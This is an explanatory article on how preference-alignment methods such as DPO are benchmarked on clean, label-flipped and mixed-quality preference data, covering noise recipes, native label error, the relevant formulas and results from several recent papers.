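# How alignment methods are benchmarked on noisy and mixed-quality preference data

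## How a benchmark on imperfect preference data works

Preference-based alignment trains a language model to give the answers that people want. The developer shows a person or another AI system a prompt with two answers and records which one they prefer. The prompt, the two answers and the label marking the preferred answer make up a preference pair, and a training set usually contains tens of thousands of pairs or more. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the preferred ones and less likely to write answers like the rejected ones.

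Many of the labels are wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put the share at 20 to 40% of the pairs that developers use, and cited an earlier measurement of 19 to 37% for crowd workers. In response, researchers have developed many training methods meant to tolerate such errors. They benchmark these methods in controlled tests, training models with several methods on data of known quality and comparing the resulting models.

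### From a pair to a score

For example, the prompt might be "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mount Everest?" Answer A, "At about 70 °C, because the air pressure is so low there," is right, and answer B, "At 100 °C, as it does everywhere," is wrong.

The experimenter first needs many pairs like this one. Gao and colleagues started with a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which has been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They had it write eight answers to each prompt and randomly grouped them into four pairs. Other researchers reuse public collections, whose answers often come from a different model than the one they will train.

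The next step is to assign a reference label, which records whether the benchmark treats A or B as better. The label can come from a person, a strong language model, or a gold reward model, which is a scoring model whose ratings the benchmark treats as the truth. If a gold reward model gives A 2.0 points and B 0.5, the reference label is A. Gao and colleagues, who wanted to align a model with 770 million parameters, trained a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences.

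The experimenter then damages the data, either by reversing the labels of randomly selected pairs or by leaving the labels alone and mixing in worse answers. If the Everest pair is selected for reversal, the training set lists B as the winner. The flip rate is the share of pairs with reversed labels.

Every method starts from the same SFT model and trains on the same corrupted dataset. For instance, in *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) swapped the winner and loser with a probability of 5, 10, 20 or 30% and gave all methods an identical corrupted copy at each level. With separate copies, one method could get an easier set of flips by chance.

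Next, the trained models answer prompts that were held out of training, such as "Why does pasta take longer to cook in the mountains?" A judge, again either a person or a model, reads two models' answers to each prompt and picks the better one, and the judge's own biases can affect the choice. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer to the other's, with a stated rule for ties. A model that wins on 310 of 500 prompts has a win rate of 62%.

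Each such number comes from one training run and one set of prompts, so researchers combine several. Gao and colleagues repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times with different random seeds and plotted the spread. Cho and colleagues averaged over 57 combinations of training data, model and test set, mostly with one run each.

### The training step in numbers

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the training method that most of these benchmarks take as their baseline. It rests on a much older statistical description of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and the chance that a labeller prefers A to B depends on the difference between the two rewards:

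P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If answer A has a reward of 2.0 and answer B has a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability that a labeller picks A is 0.82. The model therefore allows for disagreement, since about 18 of 100 honest labellers would pick B. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so two very bad answers with rewards of −6.0 and −7.5 also give 0.82.

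Older methods fitted a separate reward model to the pairs and then used reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards high rewards, with a penalty for straying from a reference model (normally the SFT model). A constant called beta (β) sets the weight of that penalty. Rafailov and colleagues used a known result about this problem: the ideal model gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only a difference of two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels and no separate reward model is necessary. What remains is the margin:

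margin = β × [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))]

Here p is a probability under the model in training and p₀ the same probability under the reference model. The margin measures how much more the trained model favours the labelled winner over the loser than the reference model does. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to make the following quantity small, averaged over all pairs:

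DPO loss = −log σ(margin)

Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5, the value Gao and colleagues used, and training has so far tripled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The margin is then 0.5 × log 6, or about 0.90, and the loss has fallen to 0.34.

If the Everest label is reversed, the same model has a margin of −0.90 on the pair and a loss of 1.24. The DPO update is also stronger, because its strength is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.29 with the correct label and 0.71 with the reversed one. On clean data this weighting helps by concentrating training on pairs that the model still orders wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could cause the model to degenerate. On noisy data the pairs that the model seems to order wrongly include the mislabelled ones, so the weighting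 emphasises those too.

Correct labels pull the other way, and Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, worked out where the two effects balance. If a share η of clean labels would favour A, the ideal margin is log(η/(1 − η)). For the Everest pair, η is 0.82 and the ideal margin is 1.5, equal to the reward difference. Randomly flipping 20% of labels lowers the share for A to 0.69 and the margin to 0.80. The preference for A shrinks by nearly half but keeps its direction, and it vanishes only at a flip rate of 50%. Systematic errors can reverse the preference. If labellers favour longer answers, for example, the share of labels for the better answer can drop below one half, and more labels of the same kind then reinforce the wrong order.

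That calculation assumes unlimited labels for each pair. With only one label per pair, there is nothing to average within the pair. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that identifying every flipped label among n pairs then requires strong true preferences, with margins on the order of log n.

### Wrong labels and poor answers

If the label on the Everest pair is reversed, swapping it back fully corrects the pair. Another pair for the same prompt might contain the answers "At 100 °C, as it does everywhere" and "At 130 °C, because thin air lets the water get hotter." A labeller who prefers the first answer is right, because it is less wrong. But both answers are false, so changing the label can't make the pair teach the model that water boils at 70 °C on Everest.

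DPO raises the probability of the winner whatever its quality. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) explain in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* that this is harmful when the winner is poor. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt sum to one, so raising a poor winner's probability lowers that of other answers, including good ones. They considered it much less serious for a good answer to be the loser, because the model has many other good answers left to give. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) supports this view with theory and experiments. Better winners consistently improved the trained model, while the quality of the losers had a limited effect.

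Real data sets contain both defects, and sometimes the prompt is at fault. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) used a committee of reward models to flag suspicious labels in HelpSteer2, a public preference set, and then read 50 of the flagged pairs. Many of the prompts were just a greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data, and the answers tended to be generic or made up. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so flipping them added new errors. In their experiments, removing suspicious pairs generally gave better models than flipping the labels, as one would expect if much of the trouble lay in the text. However, 50 pairs is a small sample, and Yeh and Li judged the pairs themselves.

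Some doubtful pairs fit neither description. The two answers may be equally good, so that neither label is right, or two labellers may want different things. For this reason, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats differences between groups of people separately from noise.

The distinction between labels and text defines the three settings. In clean data, every label agrees with the reference label. Noisy data have the same prompts and answers, but a known share of the labels are reversed. Mixed-quality data contain pairs that differ in the quality of their prompts, answers or labellers, whether or not anyone has flipped a label. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Yeh and Li describe a data set as a mixture of a high-quality and a low-quality part, and a pair belongs to the low-quality part if its prompt, answers or label is bad, so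 their definition covers both wrong labels and poor text. Data described as clean often contain errors too. Cho and colleagues use UltraFeedback, a public set of answers with quality scores, as their clean data, and they acknowledge that the pairs they left untouched can still contain natural annotation errors.

### What the comparison isolates

These benchmarks measure how much performance a method loses when only the data change. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the strictest form of this design. For each model size, the noisy and noiseless runs shared the same initial model, sequence of comparisons and evaluation prompts. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from their noiseless counterparts. Any gap between the two runs beyond the ordinary randomness of training must therefore come from those labels.

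Measuring how well a method resists noise requires comparing its scores after clean and noisy training. Cho and colleagues tested models on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts, and scored each by its win rate against the same DPO model trained on clean data. Their own method, PLC-DPO, scored 66.9% after clean training and 61.9% after training with 30% of the labels flipped. ROPO, which filters out suspicious pairs, went from 58.8% to 56.9%, and rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed flip rate, fell from 54.4% to 26.9%. PLC-DPO still scored highest with 30% flips, but ROPO's score fell least, so the ranking depends on whether the reader wants the best model or the method most resistant to noise. The figures are imprecise, because five points on 80 prompts are only four prompts and each figure comes from one run. PLC-DPO even scored higher with 20% flips (71.3%) than with none, which is more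 plausibly luck than a benefit of wrong labels.

Flipping labels suits this design because it leaves the text unchanged. Mixed-quality data are harder to control because replacing good answers with poor ones can also change their length, style and difficulty, and removing bad pairs shrinks the training set. Yeh and Li also train the SFT model on the winning answers of each data set, cleaned or original, before they apply DPO, so the starting point changes together with the preference data. Developers can still use their comparison to see whether cleaning helps over the whole procedure, but they cannot attribute the gain to the preference step.

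### No shared protocol

No standard benchmark tests methods on clean, noisy and mixed-quality data side by side, and the three settings come from separate papers. Yeh and Li noted in 2025 that even methods for cleaning preference data had no standardized evaluation, and built one, PrefCleanBench, around the errors already present in four public data sets. Work on noise-tolerant training mostly uses its own protocols. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) flipped labels at random in film-review and dialogue data, and their theory measures a method by how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible model's. *CompassDPO* (2026) flips labels in a safety data set. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) reports how well models rank existing answers but gives no win rate in its comparison of clean and noisy settings.

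| Work | Training data | Defect | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Summaries and helpfulness dialogues | 5–50% noisy labels | Win rate against the SFT model |
| Cho and colleagues, noise test | UltraFeedback | 5–30% flipped labels | Win rate against DPO trained on clean data |
| *CompassDPO* | PKU-SafeRLHF | 10–30% flipped labels | Win rate, among others, on a clean test split |
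| Yeh and Li | Four public sets | Errors already present | Share of wins and ties against a model trained on the uncleaned data; average gold reward |
| *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* | UltraFeedback | Corrupted rankings | Ranking accuracy |

Win rates measured against different opponents may not be comparable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a 60% win rate means that preference training improved on the SFT model. In Cho and colleagues' tests, it means an improvement on a model that has already been through DPO, which is much harder to beat. On the Vicuna prompts, their smallest SFT model won only 5% of the time against that opponent.

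## Making the clean and the noisy label sets

A flip rate measures how much a label set differs from the reference labels, so its meaning depends on where the reference labels came from. Suppose the Everest pair already had the wrong answer marked as the winner in the downloaded data. An experimenter who assumes that label is correct and flips it will correct the pair but count it as an error. Researchers get clean labels in three main ways: they accept the labels in a public data set, relabel the answers with a gold reward model, or discard the doubtful pairs.

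### Where the clean labels come from

Accepting the published labels takes the least work. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) does this with Anthropic HH (also called HH-RLHF), a public set of conversations in which people chose between two replies from an AI assistant. The paper's 0% condition is the original data, and its other conditions reverse 10 to 40% of the labels. The original labels come from real people, but nobody knows how many of them are wrong.

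The test pairs contain the same kind of errors. If a share n of the test labels is wrong, and a model's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers' mistakes, a model that ranks a share a of the pairs correctly will agree with a(1 − n) + (1 − a)n of the labels. In Cho, Kim and Kim's experiment, DPO agreed with 63.3% of the test labels after training on the original data. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, then by this formula DPO ranked about 77% of the pairs correctly, and a perfect model would have scored only 75%.

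Relabelling with a gold reward model removes native noise by definition. It also lets experimenters label answers that no public data set contains. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, grouped them into 300 separate pairs per prompt, and scored them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred and broke exact ties at random.

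The drawback is that the benchmark measures agreement with one model's scores. Gao and colleagues trained their gold reward models on human preference pairs, so if those people favoured long answers too much, the gold model probably overrates them too, and the benchmark counts that as correct. They also used the gold model to decide which of two test answers won. A fault in the gold model therefore shifts the training labels and the final score in the same direction, so the experiment can't reveal it. Relabelling also hides how close a comparison was, because a reward gap of 0.01 produces a label that looks as certain as one from a gap of 5.

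The third option is to keep the original labels but remove pairs where they look unreliable. One way is to keep a pair only if several labellers, or a committee of reward models like the one Yeh and Li used, pick the same winner. Another is to remove pairs whose answers are close in quality. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) dropped every UltraFeedback pair whose two scores differed by 0.5 points or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs and 1,400 of 2,000 test pairs. The remaining labels are probably more accurate, but the comparisons are also easier, so results on them may overstate how well a method works on ordinary data.

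Filtering can also distort the comparison with the clean condition. Xu and colleagues flipped labels only in the filtered set, but they trained the runs without added flips on all 61,100 pairs. Their 0% and 10% runs on UltraFeedback therefore differ in the number and difficulty of the training pairs as well as in the labels.

A researcher can also avoid the problem by choosing a task with clearer answers. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) used Anthropic's persona evaluations instead of Anthropic HH, whose labels are already noisy. Each statement in the persona evaluations either fits a given trait or doesn't, so the clean label set is much closer to noise-free. However, judging whether a statement fits a trait is a narrower task than choosing the more helpful of two long replies.

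### How much noise is there at the start?

Gao and colleagues collected disagreement rates from earlier work, covering crowd workers, language models that label according to written instructions, and reward models.

| Labeller | Data | Labels that differ from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions | 19–37% |
| Language model | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| Language model | Chatbot Arena, votes by the public | 22–36% |
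| Language model | TL;DR, summaries of Reddit posts | 22% |
| Language model | Anthropic HH | about 28–30% |
| Language model | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward model | TL;DR | 21–27% |
| Reward model | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
| Reward model | WebGPT, answers to questions | 35% |
| Reward model | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

Later papers mostly rely on figures about as old as these. Xu and colleagues cite the same collection, and Im and Li cite a 2024 estimate that 25 to 30% of the labels in Anthropic HH are noisy.

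Disagreement with a reference labeller can overstate or understate the error rate, because the reference can be wrong too. If two labellers each make independent mistakes on 15% of pairs, they will disagree on 25.5% of them. Treating one labeller as the truth would then put the other's error rate at 25.5% instead of 15%. Shared mistakes lower the estimate, because when both labellers choose the same confident but false answer, they agree and the error isn't counted. A native noise rate of 25% is therefore a reasonable working figure for a set like Anthropic HH, but not a precise measurement.

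Injected noise combines with native noise in a way that is easy to calculate. A label ends up wrong if it was right and the experimenter flipped it, or if it was wrong and the experimenter left it alone. With native noise n and an injected flip rate f that is independent of it, the final error rate e is:

e = n(1 − f) + (1 − n)f

If 25% of the labels are already wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random raises the error rate to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 35%. Flipping 40% raises it to 45%. The two rates can't just be added because some flips correct labels that were already wrong. Xu and colleagues apply the same formula to a single pair, replacing the share of correct labels with the probability that an honest labeller picks the listed winner.

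Rearranging the formula shows how much usable information remains:

1 − 2e = (1 − 2n)(1 − 2f)

The quantity 1 − 2e is the fraction of correct labels minus the fraction of wrong ones. It is 1 when the labels are perfect and 0 when they are random. If 25% of the labels are wrong before the experiment begins, it starts at 0.5, and flipping 20% of the labels then reduces it to 0.3.

So a benchmark on such data that reports results for 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% noise has actually tested 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45%. Its results can't be compared directly with those of a benchmark with gold labels, where flipping 20% of the labels makes 20% of them wrong. Its 0% column also doesn't show how a method performs on clean data. In Cho, Kim and Kim's tests, Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels, beat DPO by 66.2% to 63.3% with no labels flipped. Native noise could explain that advantage, but so could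 better tuning.

### Recipes for flipping labels

Some of the common recipes have a precedent in robotics. In 2021, Lee and colleagues published B-Pref, a benchmark for training simulated robots to move and handle objects from preferences. As Gao and colleagues describe it, B-Pref starts from a known reward and derives five imperfect labellers from it:

- a stochastic labeller, who is more likely to pick the better attempt when the reward difference is large;
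- a myopic labeller, who judges only the last part of each attempt;
- a labeller who refuses to choose between two poor attempts;
- a labeller who declares a tie when two attempts are similar;
- a labeller who makes mistakes at a fixed rate.

Gao and colleagues wanted an equivalent for language models. They kept the stochastic labeller and the fixed error rate but dropped the rest, reasoning that readers don't usually judge a text by its ending and that annotation projects rarely allow ties. They also added a labeller to represent an imperfect reward model, since developers often use AI systems for labelling.

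Let Δ be the reward gap, meaning the gold reward of the better answer minus that of the worse one. The three recipes then give these probabilities of a wrong label:

Random flips: P(flip) = ε

Boltzmann flips: P(flip) = σ(−Δ/γ)

Gaussian error in the reward: P(flip) = Φ(−Δ/s)

Random flips represent slips of attention, and every pair has the same chance ε of getting the wrong label. Boltzmann flips represent a person who is less sure which answer is better when the two rewards are close. The temperature γ sets how unsure they are. In the Gaussian recipe, the labeller misreads the rewards by a random amount and always picks the answer whose reward appears higher. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the error in the gap between the two rewards.

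Other papers use the same recipes under different names. Im and Li call data with random flips "ε-mislabeled." In their "ω-uncertain" data, each label is correct with probability σ(Δ/ω), which is the Boltzmann form with ω = γ. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses β for the temperature, which is a different quantity from the β in the DPO loss.

To reach a chosen flip rate, Gao and colleagues took 1,000 training examples and raised γ, or the corresponding Gaussian constant δ, in steps of 0.01 until the labels reached the target. They arrived at these values, among others:

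| Target flip rate | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, γ | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.75 | 3.90 | 8.00 |
| TL;DR, δ | 0.34 | 0.70 | 1.55 | 2.90 | 6.50 | 13.00 |
| Anthropic-Helpful, γ | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 2.45 | 4.95 |
| Anthropic-Helpful, δ | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 1.75 | 4.00 | 8.75 |

The same temperature produces more noise on Anthropic-Helpful, the helpfulness part of Anthropic HH, because the reward gaps there are smaller. A temperature therefore can't be interpreted without its reward model, and papers need to report the resulting flip rate. Estimating that rate from a sample of 1,000 gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points when the rate is 20%.

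On TL;DR, γ = 0.9 gives about 20% noise overall, but pairs with smaller reward gaps are much more likely to be flipped. The chance of a flip is σ(−2/0.9), or about 10%, for a pair with a reward gap of 2, and σ(−0.5/0.9), or about 36%, for a gap of 0.5.

| Reward gap | Random, ε = 20% | Boltzmann, γ = 0.9 | Gaussian, s = 1.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 36% | 37% |
| 1.5 (the Everest pair) | 20% | 16% | 17% |
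| 2 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 1% | 0.5% |

The Boltzmann and Gaussian columns are almost identical. In the calibration table, δ is always about 1.7 times γ, the standard factor for approximating a sigmoid with a normal curve. This match requires reading δ as the error in the gap between the two answers' rewards. Gao and colleagues define it as the error in each answer's reward, which would make s about 1.4 times larger. But the Gaussian recipe would then flip well over 20% of the TL;DR pairs at δ = 1.55, so the values are consistent only if δ is the error in the gap. Their three recipes therefore amount to two in practice, one that spreads errors evenly and one that concentrates them on pairs with similar rewards.

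It is also debatable whether all Boltzmann flips should count as noise. At γ = 1 the recipe is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, which DPO assumes honest labellers follow. Going by the calibration table, such labellers would differ from the reference on 20–25% of the TL;DR pairs and 25–30% of the dialogue pairs. The benchmark counts all of these differences as errors because its reference always marks the higher-reward response as preferred. DPO needs no correction for them because it learns from them how strong each preference is.

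### The experiment by Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues used these recipes to make the first systematic measurement of how the flip rate affects a language model trained on preferences. They used DPO to train T5-Large, from a model family already old by 2024, to summarize Reddit posts and to reply helpfully in dialogue. They scored the results by win rate against the SFT model.

Raising the noise level by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Gao and colleagues mention only the larger drop in their abstract, and Xu and colleagues repeat it as if it held at any noise level.

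The surplus of correct labels helps explain the steep end of the curve. Raising noise from 10% to 20% cuts the surplus by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, while raising it from 40% to 45% cuts it by half, from 0.2 to 0.1. Im and Li show theoretically that when good and bad examples are hard to tell apart, the number of pairs needed for reliable learning grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)². By that rule, 40% noise takes four times as many pairs as 30%, and 45% takes four times as many again. If the data set stays the same size, performance should therefore fall quickly as noise rises.

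At 45% noise, the trained models still beat the SFT model more than half the time. Gao and colleagues suggest this is why developers get useful results from very noisy labels. At 50% noise, the win rate dropped below one half. Labels at that level contain no information about quality, so training can only change the model at random, and random changes are more likely to worsen than improve a model already tuned on good examples.

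They found no significant difference between the three types of noise at the same flip rate, and concluded that, of the two, only the rate matters. The Boltzmann and Gaussian recipes flip nearly the same pairs, so their similar results are unsurprising. The match with random flips is more informative, because random flips also reverse pairs in which one answer is far better and so might be expected to do more harm.

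Gao and colleagues then tried to limit the damage. Raising β, which holds the model closer to its starting point, didn't help and sometimes made the results on TL;DR worse. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, was clearly harmful.

Filtering worked better, but only for some types of noise. They computed a confidence σ(Δ) for each pair from the gold rewards and removed pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 removed nothing, so the confidence must have depended only on the size of the reward gap, not on whether the label was right. A threshold of 0.8 kept only pairs with a gap of at least 1.39, which discarded more than half of the data. With Boltzmann or Gaussian noise, the models improved consistently despite the smaller data set, which makes sense because these types of noise mostly mislabel pairs with close rewards. At γ = 0.9, for example,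 every remaining pair has a flip chance below 18%, and most have a much lower one. With random noise, filtering left the share of wrong labels unchanged and did not help. A threshold of 0.99 left so little data that performance suffered under every type of noise.

So the type of noise did matter for the remedy. The measured benefit is also an optimistic estimate, because the filter used the gold reward, which developers don't have. If they did, they could correct the labels instead. Gao and colleagues suggest model ensembles and other ways of estimating confidence, but didn't test them.

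The results came from one training method and two small models, and Gao and colleagues left other models and methods to future work. Im and Li have since trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and two related methods at flip rates from 0 to 50%, averaging over 10 runs, and found that accuracy also fell to the level of guessing at 50%. How soon it began to fall depended on the data. For the trait "willingness to make acausal trades", the model represented positive and negative statements very differently, and accuracy held up until the noise was high. Accuracy began to fall much sooner for "desire to remove safety precautions", where the representations of the two groups were more similar. Random and Boltzmann flips showed similar trends.

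Cho, Kim and Kim tested label noise on a larger chat model, Mistral-7B, which they trained on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a public set of prompts, from 32.1% to 25.1%. This seven-point drop is in line with the gently sloping part of Gao and colleagues' curve, although the opponent and the judge were different.

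### Why flip rates stop at one half

Benchmarks rarely go beyond 50% noise, because at higher flip rates most of the labels are wrong. At 70%, the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones is −0.4. The labels still contain as much information as they would at 30%, because someone who knew they were mostly reversed could swap every winner and loser and be left with 30% noise.

A training method can't detect the reversal from the labels alone. Data in which 70% of the labels are wrong look exactly like data with 30% noise from a population with the opposite tastes. To tell the two apart, the developer needs outside information, such as a few trusted labels or a model that is already somewhat accurate at picking good answers. Without it, a method that follows the majority of the labels will learn the wrong preference.

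The same limit applies to individual pairs and to groups of similar pairs, which explains why Gao and colleagues found so little difference between types of noise. Under random flips below 50%, every pair is more likely to have the right label than the wrong one. With Boltzmann and Gaussian flips, even the closest call has a flip chance of no more than 50%, so all three recipes weaken the signal without reversing it anywhere. But an overall flip rate of 20% can also arise when a fifth of the pairs are always wrong and the rest are always right. If the wrong pairs have something in common, such as a long winning answer, the model can learn the reversed preference for that whole group.

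### Errors that depend on the content

Length-dependent flips are the simplest example. Cho, Kim and Kim flipped labels according to answer length so that the data favoured shorter answers. In a hypothetical data set where the longer answer wins 55% of the time, randomly flipping 20% of all labels lowers that only to 53%. Making the same number of flips only in pairs where the longer answer won lowers it to 35%, so the data then favour shorter answers by almost two to one.

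They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH with both kinds of flips and measured the share of test pairs that each model ranked in line with the original label:

| Method | Type of flip | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO | Length-dependent | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Dr. DPO | Random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
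| Dr. DPO | Length-dependent | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |

At a flip rate of 20%, random flips barely affected DPO's accuracy, while length-dependent flips lowered it by nine points, to near chance. Dr. DPO did well with random flips but fell below 50% with length-dependent ones, meaning it ranked most test pairs the wrong way round. The overall pattern is more reliable than the individual numbers. DPO scored worse with 10% length-dependent flips than with 20%, which is probably chance, and the results have no error bars. The results also measure how well a model ranks existing answers, while Gao and colleagues measured how good its own answers were. Even so, DPO's accuracy differs by five points or more between the two types of flip at every noise level except 30%, so the flip rate is probably not all that matters.

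Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, treat such errors as the work of labellers who apply a different standard. In their model of content-aware noise, the probability that the data favour one answer is a mixture:

P(observed) = (1 − ε₁ − ... − εₖ) × P(true) + ε₁ × P(bias 1) + ... + εₖ × P(bias k)

Each ε is the share of labels that come from one biased standard, such as "the longer answer wins." Random flips are the special case where the only biased standard is the exact opposite of the true one. Most real biases still produce many correct labels, so ε is usually larger than the flip rate. If 30% of the labels come from people who always pick the longer answer, and the longer answer is worse in 40% of the pairs, only 12% of all labels are wrong. A "30% noise" condition in this framework is therefore not comparable with 30% random flips.

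Afzali and colleagues built biased examples from extreme cases. For length bias, they took the UltraFeedback pairs with the largest differences in length and marked the longer answer as the winner. For harmfulness, they selected Anthropic HH pairs in which a reward model scored one answer as much more harmful, and reversed the label so that the more harmful answer won. When they combined the two biases, however, the length component consisted of pairs whose preferred answer was already much longer. Adding those pairs strengthens the link between length and winning without changing any labels, so a flip rate can't measure this kind of corruption.

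The length experiment shows how hard it is to measure the effect of such noise. Afzali and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with 30% and 50% of labels biased toward longer answers, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the SFT model on 150 prompts. When the share of biased labels rose from 30% to 50%, DPO's average answer length grew from 407 to 418 tokens, while its win rate barely changed, from 36.2% to 35.5%. rDPO, the loss that corrects for an assumed flip rate, had the highest win rates (57.0% and 58.3%) and also the longest answers (450 and 472 tokens). If GPT-4 also prefers longer answers, a model can win partly by learning the bias that the experimenters added. They also didn't publish results for training without the bias, so readers can't tell how much damage it did.

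Xu and colleagues let the flip probability depend on several features of the pair at once. They generate this instance-dependent noise with a small logistic model based on the length of the two answers, how likely the language model is to write them, and how strongly it favours one over the other. The logistic model starts with random weights, which they adjust until the desired share of pairs has a predicted flip probability of at least 0.8. They then flip the labels of those pairs and leave the rest unchanged. Although the method is described in terms of probabilities, a pair's features fully determine whether its label is flipped once the weights are set.

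Xu and colleagues flipped labels this way in HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic HH with a larger quality gap between the answers, and trained Pythia-1B on it with DPO. As the flip rate rose from 0 to 40% in steps of 10 points, the model's accuracy on clean test pairs fell from 98.9% to 93.5, 83.5, 73.3 and 58.6%. These accuracies are close to the share of training labels left unflipped, as one would expect if the model had learned the flips as a rule and applied it to similar test pairs. Random flips would contain no such rule, but Xu and colleagues didn't test them on the same data.

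The win rate against the SFT model fell even more sharply, from 87.0% without flips to 34.1% with 10% of the labels flipped. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the drop at 10% noise was less than ten points. The two experiments used different models, data and judges, so the type of noise may not explain the whole gap. On UltraFeedback, the same recipe lowered DPO's win rate far less, from 67.0% to 56.4% at a flip rate of 20%. The win rate then recovered to 64.4% at 40%, although DPO's accuracy had dropped to 51.9%. One possible reason is that the two answers in HH_Golden come from clearly different sources, as Xu and colleagues note. A flipped pair there pushes the model towards a recognizably worse style of writing, whereas both answers in an UltraFeedback pair may be good enough to imitate.

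## Making the mixed-quality data sets

A preference data set can contain vague prompts and correctly labelled pairs of poor answers, as well as wrong labels. A flip rate measures only the wrong labels, so researchers who study these other defects treat the data set as a mixture of good and bad pairs.

### The mixture model

Yeh and Li define the mixture for PrefCleanBench as follows:

P = (1 − α) × P₊ + α × P₋

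Here P₊ is the high-quality source, P₋ is the low-quality source, whose pairs have a bad prompt, bad answers or a bad label, and α is the share of pairs that come from P₋. A perfect cleaning method would leave only pairs from P₊.

The share α is the fraction of the data drawn from P₋, which can differ from the fraction with wrong labels. For example, a vague prompt with a correctly labelled pair of answers belongs to P₋ but adds no wrong label. If the two sources have error rates e₊ and e₋, the overall error rate is (1 − α)e₊ + αe₋.

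Nobody knows α for a real data set. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without a ground truth they can't count how many bad pairs a cleaning method catches or how many good ones it discards. They can only compare the models trained on the cleaned data.

### Careful and careless labellers

Suppose careful labellers marked 700 of 1,000 pairs and got 10% wrong, while careless labellers marked the other 300 and got 40% wrong. Together they got 70 + 120 = 190 pairs wrong, so the overall error rate is 19%.

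Some training methods correct for noise by assuming one flip rate for all pairs. At 19% noise, the share of correct labels exceeds the share of wrong ones by 0.62, so such a method in effect divides the observed surplus by 0.62 to recover the full preference. The result should be 1 for every group:

| Labellers | Pairs | Wrong labels | Share correct minus share wrong | After correcting for 19% noise |
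|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 700 | 70 | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| Careless | 300 | 120 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| All | 1,000 | 190 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The correction is right on average but wrong for each group. The mistakes cancel if both groups labelled the same kinds of pairs. But if the careless labellers handled all the medical prompts, the model would learn medical preferences at about a third of their proper strength and all other preferences too strongly.

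The example also shows how a smaller data set can be better than a larger one. Im and Li's rule for how many pairs reliable learning needs implies that n pairs with error rate e are about as useful as n(1 − 2e)² perfectly labelled ones. The 700 careful pairs are therefore as useful as 448 perfect ones, and the 300 careless pairs as useful as only 12. All 1,000 pairs together, with every label trusted equally, are as useful as 384. A developer who knew which labels came from the careless group would do better to discard them than to keep or flip them, since flipping would raise that group's error rate from 40% to 60%.

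### Changing one property at a time

Finding out which defects matter requires varying the labeller, the prompt, the answers and the gap in quality between the answers separately. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic attempt at this in *AIR*. They collected answers from 17 open models, had a language model score each answer from 0 to 9, and trained with plain DPO on 30,000 pairs in each experiment.

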